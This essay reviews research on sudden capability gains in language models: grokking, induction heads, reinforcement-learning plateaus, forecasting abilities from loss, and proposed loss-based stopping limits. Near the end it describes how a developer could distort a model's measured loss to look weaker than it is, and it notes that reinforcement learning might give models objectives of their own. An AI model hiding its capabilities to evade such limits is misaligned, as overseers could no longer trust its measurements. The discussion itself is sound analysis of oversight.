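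To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 versions of a puzzle. In each version, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd number. Some versions were much more common than others. As the networks got larger, the ability to solve each version appeared abruptly at a certain size, roughly in order from the most common version to the least, while the total loss fell smoothly.

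Real language models fit the theory less closely. The researchers examined Pythia, a family of open models, and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions use many skills at once, which would explain the gradual curves but also makes the theory harder to test. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can accurately predict how the loss changes with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training.

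If the theory is roughly right, a model could gain an important ability suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly. Training would add skills in order of how often they help to predict text, which may have little to do with how much they matter. Noticing one's own mistakes during a long project might help with one prediction in 10,000, so a model could learn to do this with almost no change in its loss. A model also couldn't do a task that needs many skills until it had learned the rarest of them, much as in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about a missing piece.

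### How often performance follows a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. The other 28 included some sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks where scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy to follow, or showed no trend.

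Small changes to an experiment could also change the curve's shape. On CommonsenseQA, a quiz about everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices. The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and the three researchers warn that better methods may make performance more predictable.

More recent work suggests that careless training can hide regular patterns in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as how far each training step moves the parameters. When they tried only four combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law for the loss, but with 256 they got an accurate one.

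That result is about loss. On abilities, the 2026 paper concludes from earlier research that better scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity. It also relies on another team's finding that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted them. This is in some tension with the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found among models with similar losses. The findings could both be true if models with the same loss differ mainly in skills they are only just able to learn.

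*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a stricter standard for calling an ability emergent. The jump should still appear when researchers use a different scoring method, separate the results for easy and hard questions, or change the prompt. There should also be evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. Neither Wei and colleagues' examples nor Du and colleagues' thresholds meet this standard, since neither team looked for such a mechanism.

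### The dispute over the word "emergence"

Krakauer and colleagues think that AI researchers misuse the word "emergent". In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description that still makes good predictions. For example, engineers can predict how water will flow through a pipe without following each molecule. Emergence does not have to be sudden or surprising. They would call an ability emergent only if the network also forms new, simplified representations that explain its success, and a rising exam score can't show that it has.

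They also separate emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean using a few simple ideas to solve a wide range of problems. A calculator is very capable but not intelligent, and they think language models have at best shown emergent capabilities. Havlík thinks they use "emergent" too narrowly. In his view, an ability is emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single neurons. He thinks arguments about scoring and loss thresholds don't address this.

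The choice of definition makes little difference to the danger. Krakauer and colleagues expect language models to exceed people in many capabilities, as calculators already do in arithmetic. A system with enough such capabilities could do great harm without meeting their definition of intelligence. Even an ability that grew smoothly could surprise the system's developers if nobody had tested for it.

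### What it would take for general ability to jump

Sudden gains on particular tasks are quite likely, but this research gives little direct evidence of a sudden gain in general ability. Suppose models go from failing to succeeding at each of 100 tasks at a different size, with those sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. Models would gain 50 tasks between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the other 50 between 10 billion and 100 billion. The average score would rise steadily even though performance on each task jumped. General ability would jump only if many of the thresholds were close together.

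Better reliability alone would not make many abilities appear at once. A model that makes mistakes on 5% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. For the same chance of success, the task can be 69 steps long at a 1% error rate and about 690 at 0.1%. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, so it may quickly go from nearly always failing a particular task to nearly always completing it, while the range of tasks it can do grows steadily.

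Thresholds for many tasks could coincide if the tasks all needed the same missing ability. Performance on the four tests in the study by Du and colleagues began to rise at about the same loss, but two of the tests are close Chinese counterparts of the other two, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Step-by-step reasoning is a better example. It helps with many kinds of problem, and in 2022 it helped only the largest models. Another technique like it could improve a model's performance on a wide range of tasks at once, but someone would have to discover it or reinforcement learning would have to produce it. Most of the studies above looked at pretraining, so they provide little evidence about how abruptly reinforcement learning can add abilities.

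Developers can also create a jump by making a model much larger in one go. In the example with 100 tasks, a company that went straight from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would have a new model that could do all 100. This would not require a chain reaction or a missing piece. The company could avoid much of the surprise by training a model of an intermediate size first. A model a tenth as large, trained on a tenth of the data, needs only about a hundredth of the computing power.

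## Sudden changes within a single training run

Training a smaller model first does not protect a developer from a change partway through the large run. The best-studied change of this kind is grokking, a model's late switch from memorising examples to solving new ones.

### The grokking experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to divide modulo 97. This arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round to 0 after 96, like a clock with 97 hours. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information that 5 comes after 4. It had to work out the missing answers from the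 ones it had seen.

The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the test examples until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect on them only near step 1,000,000. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The improvement came late but was not instantaneous, and it looks steeper than it was on the usual graphs because they plot training steps on a logarithmic scale.

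The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the examples, removing another 1% lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose at about the same time. On one complicated formula, the network only memorised its training examples in the time allowed, even with 95% of the examples.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Whether it occurred depended largely on the size of the network's parameters at the start of training, so developers partly control grokking through the settings they choose.

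### What happened inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer had learned to add modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means rotating by one angle and then by the other. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly

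score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The five values of k are different speeds of rotation, and the network needs several because one speed barely separates some answers. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With all five speeds weighted equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, it did no better than guessing. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

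They then went back to saved copies of the network from earlier in training and calculated two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method improves. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples without those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. Both changed fairly smoothly, long before the network could do new sums:

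| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Performance on new sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method grows and starts to replace memory | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Improves suddenly |

A gradual change inside the network can have an abrupt effect because the two methods compete. Suppose that, on a new sum, the memorising method adds 10 points to a wrong answer and the general method adds points to the right one. The network gets the sum wrong until the general method adds more than 10 points. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the jump, but the loss on new sums also fell suddenly.

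### Memory against a general rule

Grokking also raises the question of why training keeps changing a network that already gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point to weight decay, a common technique that penalises large parameters. The training program minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

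where α sets the strength of the penalty. If two methods both give the right answers, the program can still lower the total by shifting towards the one that needs smaller parameters. Suppose memorising costs one unit per example, while a general rule costs 1,000 units however many examples there are. Memorising is cheaper for 500 examples, and the rule is cheaper for 5,000. Grokking happens when the rule is cheaper but takes longer to learn. In a simple simulation, it disappeared if the researchers made the rule more expensive than memorising or let the network learn both equally fast.

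Their theory made some surprising predictions. A network that has learned the rule should lose it if it then trains on only a few of the same examples, because memorising becomes more efficient again. Accuracy on the other examples did fall to almost zero when the number of training examples was below a critical value, and that value did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The theory also implied that networks could end up half-way when the two methods were about equally efficient. The researchers found at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs, including one network that finished with 83% accuracy.

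This is good evidence for the theory, but weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division experiment did not use any. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also has some built-in tendency to favour efficient solutions. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has a different explanation for the delay. It suggests that the network gets stuck in a state that small changes cannot dislodge, until random variation between batches of examples happens to knock it out. The waiting time τ then follows

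ln τ ∝ B/η

where B is the number of examples per training step and η is the size of the step. By this formula, if a network took 1,000 steps to escape, doubling B would raise the wait to 1,000,000. The derivation is for a simplified network, but it suggests that ordinary settings could have a huge effect on when a jump comes.

Neither explanation gives a strong reason to expect large language models to grok everything at once. Varma and colleagues say the change is sharp only because there is no intermediate method between memorising and the general rule. A language model has to learn many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic. It learns them at different speeds, and there are many partly general methods for each.

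### Induction heads

One sudden change, in how well language models learn from context, affects almost everything they do. Learning from context means using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked the change to a mechanism made of two attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. One head labels each token with the token before it. The other, called the induction head, uses those labels to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, and makes the model more likely to predict it again. If "Dursley" has followed every "Mrs" in a story, the model will expect it after the next one.

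"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

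This change produced a small bump in the overall loss, even though the loss averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would not visibly change it. In large models, the bump came only 1–2% of the way through training.

Models with a single layer can't normally form induction heads, and their ability to learn from context never jumped. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared, and it came earlier in deeper models. Removing the heads from small models also took away much of their ability to learn from context. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, some based on 15 points in training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds direct evidence from somewhat larger models on an artificial prediction task. Disabling the induction heads reduced the performance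 of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely reduced that of a model with 3 billion, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

Induction heads may not be the only example of a sudden change during training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a study in which attention patterns that reflect grammar appeared abruptly, and the loss then dropped. It also cites research in which the ability to learn from context appeared and then faded as training continued. A test at the end of a run could therefore miss an ability the model had earlier.

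### Looking for jumps in language models

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, statistics on its vocabulary changed abruptly as it went from producing fragments to proper words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This was one tiny model, and learning to spell is very different from learning to reason.

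*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and found no point at which its performance jumped in all areas at once. The loss on different groups of training texts levelled off at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later, with a longer delay for harder material. Accuracy jumped within each group, but this is weaker evidence of sudden learning than it looks, because the researchers grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time. A group chosen this way will show a sharp rise at that point even if the model learns the subject gradually, one question after another.

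### When reward stays at zero

Reinforcement learning can stall for a simpler reason. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so the program has nothing to reinforce. With 48 problems per training step and 16 attempts at each, there are 768 attempts per step:

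| Chance that an attempt succeeds | How often a success comes |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | About 8 in every step |
| 0.01% | One every 13 steps |
| 0.0001% | One every 1,300 steps |

Each success makes further successes more likely, so a model can make almost no visible progress for a long time and then improve very quickly.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, saw this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build factories to sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen any during pretraining. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a reward only for complete solutions did not help. The researchers then gave it partial credit for a while, based on how many test cases its program passed, before returning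 to rewarding only complete solutions. For about another 450 steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching nearly 100%.

Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never found a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles helped only if they were similar enough to the target puzzles. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model, but equally difficult number puzzles did not.

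Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed when a mixture of easy and hard problems can prevent a long plateau. In their simplified model, a problem takes L steps, and Δ is the chance of taking the right step minus the chance of taking a typical wrong one. The push that training gives towards better steps is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

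For simplicity, the following table uses the same Δ for short and long problems, although the long ones would normally have a lower one:

| Δ | Push from 5-step problems | Push from 35-step problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | practically none |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.00008 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

At first, the model learns only from the short problems. As it becomes more reliable, it starts to learn from the long ones too. Problems of intermediate length make this transition smoother. Without them, the model may have little left to learn from the short problems before it can start learning from the long ones. It then makes very slow progress until it can suddenly solve the long ones.

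Huang and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to multiply. When the mixture had small gaps in difficulty, such as every length from 3 to 9 digits, the models learned one length after another. With larger gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits, they took much longer to improve on the next length, and their score on the hardest problems stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. This confirms the long plateau for the hardest problems, but not the jump that should eventually follow.

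### Whether frontier training could jump

On large mixtures of problems, reinforcement learning looks much smoother. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the average score in the second half well. But they normally left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because including them made the fits less stable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found such predictions very reliable in mathematics up to twice the computing power, but less so in coding and planning.

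A smooth average can hide sudden changes on individual problems, as in the quantization model of pretraining. If a model goes from never solving one problem out of 1,000 to always solving it, its average score rises by 0.1 percentage points. Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers separately track the problems a model has never solved, since easier ones dominate the average.

But averaging would not smooth out a jump in a skill that many tasks share. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 problems require a model to notice its own mistakes, and the model can already do everything else they require. When it learns to notice its mistakes, its average score could rise by up to 30 points.

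Sun and colleagues found something like this on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-4B on six kinds of programming problem about bouncing balls, and the model's success rate jumped from near zero to about 70% around training step 200. All six kinds required it to simulate collisions correctly. Afterwards it could also solve 60–70% of some problems that combined two kinds, which it had almost never solved before. It still failed at problems that needed a new approach, such as finding a starting position from which a ball would repeat the same path forever.

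Induction heads give a model a much more general skill, but they form so early in training that the model can do little else at the time. None of these experiments shows a skill that general appearing suddenly in an already capable model, as Yudkowsky and Soares's missing piece would.

Frontier developers can make sudden jumps less likely by training on problems that span many difficulties without large gaps. The risk is greatest at the edge of what models can do, where a developer may have no slightly easier version of a problem and no way to give partial credit. A sudden gain on a particular kind of hard problem seems quite likely there.

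### Early warning from inside the model

Nanda and colleagues showed that an ability can grow measurably inside a network before it affects the network's answers, and grokking remains the most complete demonstration of this. However, they needed the finished network to find out which five frequencies to measure, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says researchers still usually develop such measures after training and then apply them to copies of the model saved earlier in training.

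The closest thing to a test at scale is Li and colleagues' study of OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They found that as the model improved, it sent related texts along increasingly similar routes. This similarity closely tracked accuracy in all four subject areas, while the training loss did not. But they calculated the correlation only from the point where accuracy had begun its steady rise. The study therefore offers a way to follow progress already under way with little computation, but doesn't show that the measure can give advance warning.

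Researchers may find it easier to predict when a mechanism will form if they already understand it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time. Nobody has a comparable rule for an ability such as planning a long project.

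Partial scores are easier to collect than internal measures, but they can mislead. In the Manufactoria experiments, the partial score rose and then levelled off both on the puzzles the model went on to master and on the harder ones it never solved, so a developer watching that score could not have told whether the model was about to succeed. Internal measures might do better when a developer trains a series of similar models, because researchers could identify the mechanism behind an ability in one model and watch for it in the next. This would not help with an ability that no earlier model had.

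## Whether developers can predict what the next model will do

Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's loss, but its abilities are much harder to forecast. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that this combination creates risk. Predictable loss makes a big training run a safer investment, so companies keep paying for larger models without knowing which abilities, useful or harmful, the models will have.

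### How far ahead forecasts have reached

OpenAI made two kinds of forecast about GPT-4 before it had finished training, and published them in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the loss, it trained much smaller models and fitted the curve

loss = a · C^−b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and c is a floor that no amount of computing power can remove. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

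The other forecast was about an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI found that, for suitable groups of problems,

−average of ln(pass rate) ≈ α · C^−k

Suppose the left-hand side is 2.0 for a small model and falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in computing power. After three such increases, it has fallen to 1.4, 0.98 and then 0.69, while the typical pass rate has risen from 14% to 25%, 38% and then 50%. OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and extended it to GPT-4. The forecasts were good for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones.

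This method can't forecast an ability that the small models lack completely, and that limitation matters a great deal for dangerous abilities. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, the logarithm is infinite and there is nothing to fit. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the series could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so it could forecast only the growth of abilities that the small models already had, even if weakly.

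Even a clear trend can reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it answered almost perfectly.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would first appear. They gave small models extra training on a task the models could not yet do. Models with this training rose above chance at a smaller size than usual, and more examples lowered that size further. The researchers measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extended the pattern back to zero examples to estimate when models would succeed without extra training. On some of the four tests, this worked for models trained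 with up to about four times the computing power of the largest one in the study.

| What researchers forecast | How much more computing power the larger model used |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 times |
| GPT-4's success on selected programming problems | At least 1,000 times |
| When a model would rise above chance on a known test | Up to 4 times |

A company that trains its next model with ten times the computing power would already be beyond the range in the last row. All these forecasts of abilities also required an existing test.

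### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. OpenAI had kept such figures private since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki also proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set safety standards.

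OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms instead of bits, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, so the perplexity is e^loss. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists the main values with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What came with it |
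| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a long text. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million (e^15) times more probable to the model. This shows how small gains per token could reflect a much better grasp of what a whole program is for, though it doesn't mean the model is millions of times more capable.

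Pachocki's account suggests that OpenAI had not predicted its model's mathematical results. Soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to math problems that had been open for years appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more abilities that will change the field when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones, and he thinks nobody may be testing for them today.

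OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems, so Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss is slightly too strong as a general claim about forecasting. But much weaker models could sometimes solve those problems. Nobody had said in 2023 that a loss of 0.76 would bring new mathematics, and Pachocki doesn't name a capability for the next window either. He predicts only that something important will happen, so almost any impressive result at a loss of 0.69 would seem to confirm his forecast.

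Models may reach the next window soon. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Starting from a loss of 0.76, models would reach the window in five to six months at the newer rate, or about three years at the older one.

Outsiders can't tell whether this acceleration would have surprised OpenAI. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training, a graph that would help answer the question. OpenAI's scaling laws could have predicted every point if the company simply spent much more on pretraining in 2026, but probably not if it found a better training method.

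The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that some of the change in slope might also come from the way OpenAI measures loss, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Newer models also train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at everything else. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. If the new tokenizer put 5% more text into each token, a model that was no better at prediction would have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, so a model whose loss stayed at 0.91 would have improved.

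Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that near the floor a small fall could be a large advance. Suppose the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.30, the model has removed 13% of its avoidable error, which could be routine progress, but if the floor is 0.65, it has removed 55%.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He objected to basing a limit on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning. His figures include two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

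Public scores show much the same gap. The following table combines pairs of models whose losses are similar, according to Kaplan's figures and Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI:

| Models with similar loss | Time between releases | Scores | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 7 months | 128.8 and 142.7 | 14 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 14 months | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21 |
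| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 33 months | 126.2 and 153.3 | 27 |

The best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the first row of the table shows a year's worth of progress with hardly any change in loss. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an even cleaner comparison. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, from the same pretrained model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher.

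In a statistical analysis of 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of recent progress comes from outside pretraining. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one before post-training on the same texts, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

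index score = a + b · loss + c · release date

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. According to the fit, if two models released a year apart had the same loss, the newer one would score 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that gain came from something other than lower loss, such as better reinforcement learning or more computation for each answer.

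Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, which somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to measure loss on code, though he did not test OpenAI's models. He is unsure whether the 52% applies to closed models. Judging by the last row of the table above, OpenAI's progress before 2026 came almost entirely from outside pretraining, so its share must sometimes have been much higher than 52%.

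Models with similar losses can also have very uneven abilities. Cornelißen mentions SWE-CoWork, a test in which coding agents work in a simulated company. A week before Pachocki published his essay on models that solve open mathematical problems, the best agents on that test passed almost two-thirds of the individual checks but completed only 8 of 101 tasks. No one could have predicted from the loss alone that current models would find new proofs before they could reliably finish a job with colleagues.

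### The jumps of 2026

Overall scores have been the easiest to forecast. Epoch AI calls extending the trend in its index a "naive forecast". Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so a forecaster who added 14 points a year would have expected a best score of about 168 in early November. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. That score was about five months ahead of the forecast.

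That is a noticeable jump, but the index isn't precise enough to measure its size exactly. The 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166, which is wider than the gap between forecast and result. Epoch AI's scores for older models also shift by a point or so between editions.

Trend lines did much worse when developers adopted a new method. Models without reasoning training gained only about 6 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4o in May 2024 gives a best score of about 138 by December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155, which would have taken nearly three more years at the old rate. Even a perfectly fitted line would have missed this, because nothing in the earlier scores indicated that reasoning models were about to arrive.

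Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is likely because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If so, a company's training plans may predict the next model's abilities better than the trend in average scores does.

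ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models can go from failing a new kind of test to succeeding at it. It consists of small games whose rules and aims players must work out for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified.

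Every model scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. They could have looked at the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. That comparison would have suggested that models would soon score well on ARC-AGI-3 too, but they took less than half as long to do so.

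The size of the jump also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Someone who predicted the model's abilities correctly could therefore still have been wrong about its score by 30 points. Even on the standard setup, a rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months would have been a very large change.

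The jump in mathematics, where 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in six months, was further from any historical trend. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, mathematicians had resolved fewer than that in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and the best single year had four. A forecaster using that rate of less than one a year would have expected at most one solution in six months.

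OpenAI's releases help explain why the number rose so fast. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines these papers, which solve 63% of the problems completely and prove special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about 9% of them. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing time and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

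If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, a company can try every well-known problem in a field at once, which no group of mathematicians could do. Much of the sudden increase may therefore have come from making thousands of cheap attempts with a modest success rate. A year earlier, a model with a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about four results from the same list, and few people would have thought that worth the money.

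That account makes the jump easier to understand afterwards, but the success rate was hard to forecast. OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, about five times the October rate. The rate depends heavily on which problems a company chooses, so two published figures aren't enough to establish a trend.

Experts also had trouble predicting the order in which results would come. The October papers include a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined anyone would prove this weaker result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later.

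People who expected thresholds, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, had warned that jumps of this kind were possible, but had not said that mathematics would be next or when the jump would come. Gradualists can point out that Epoch AI's index stayed within about five months of its trend throughout. Average ability moved roughly as expected during 2026, but abilities that could change a whole profession still arrived with little warning.

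### Limits based on loss

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point". He proposes that companies agree on "common limits", which would combine loss with other measurements. No company would cross the first limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. The companies would then move on to the next limit. For a milestone, Cornelißen gives the example of a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

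Loss has advantages for this purpose. Benchmarks soon become useless as models reach the top score, but OpenAI has used the same kind of loss measurement for years. A developer can also forecast the loss before a run and watch it fall during training, so it can stop before reaching the limit. That isn't possible with an ability the developer discovers only by testing the finished model.

A limit on loss would also cover models that become much better while staying under a fixed limit on computing power. This could happen because developers keep finding ways to get a lower loss from the same number of chips. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus prefers perplexity for this reason, in a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes, though he is not sure it is exactly the right measure.

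However, a limit on loss would not stop developers from improving models in other ways. Kaplan warns that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning on long tasks could also give a model objectives of its own, so a limit meant to prevent unexpected capabilities could make this other kind of accident more likely.

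Ivanov concludes that, if his result applies to closed models, freezing perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, because gains from other sources would continue. He thinks that might still be worthwhile. But that limit depends on his formula, in which post-training adds the same number of points whatever the loss. A freeze would slow progress more than he estimates if reinforcement learning works better on a stronger pretrained model, and less if companies moved their money from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

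Companies might also make their models look worse than they are. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be highly capable, but its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability. A smaller distortion would be harder to notice. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and its developer makes it assign 1% of correct tokens a millionth of their usual probability. Its measured loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14, to 0.84.

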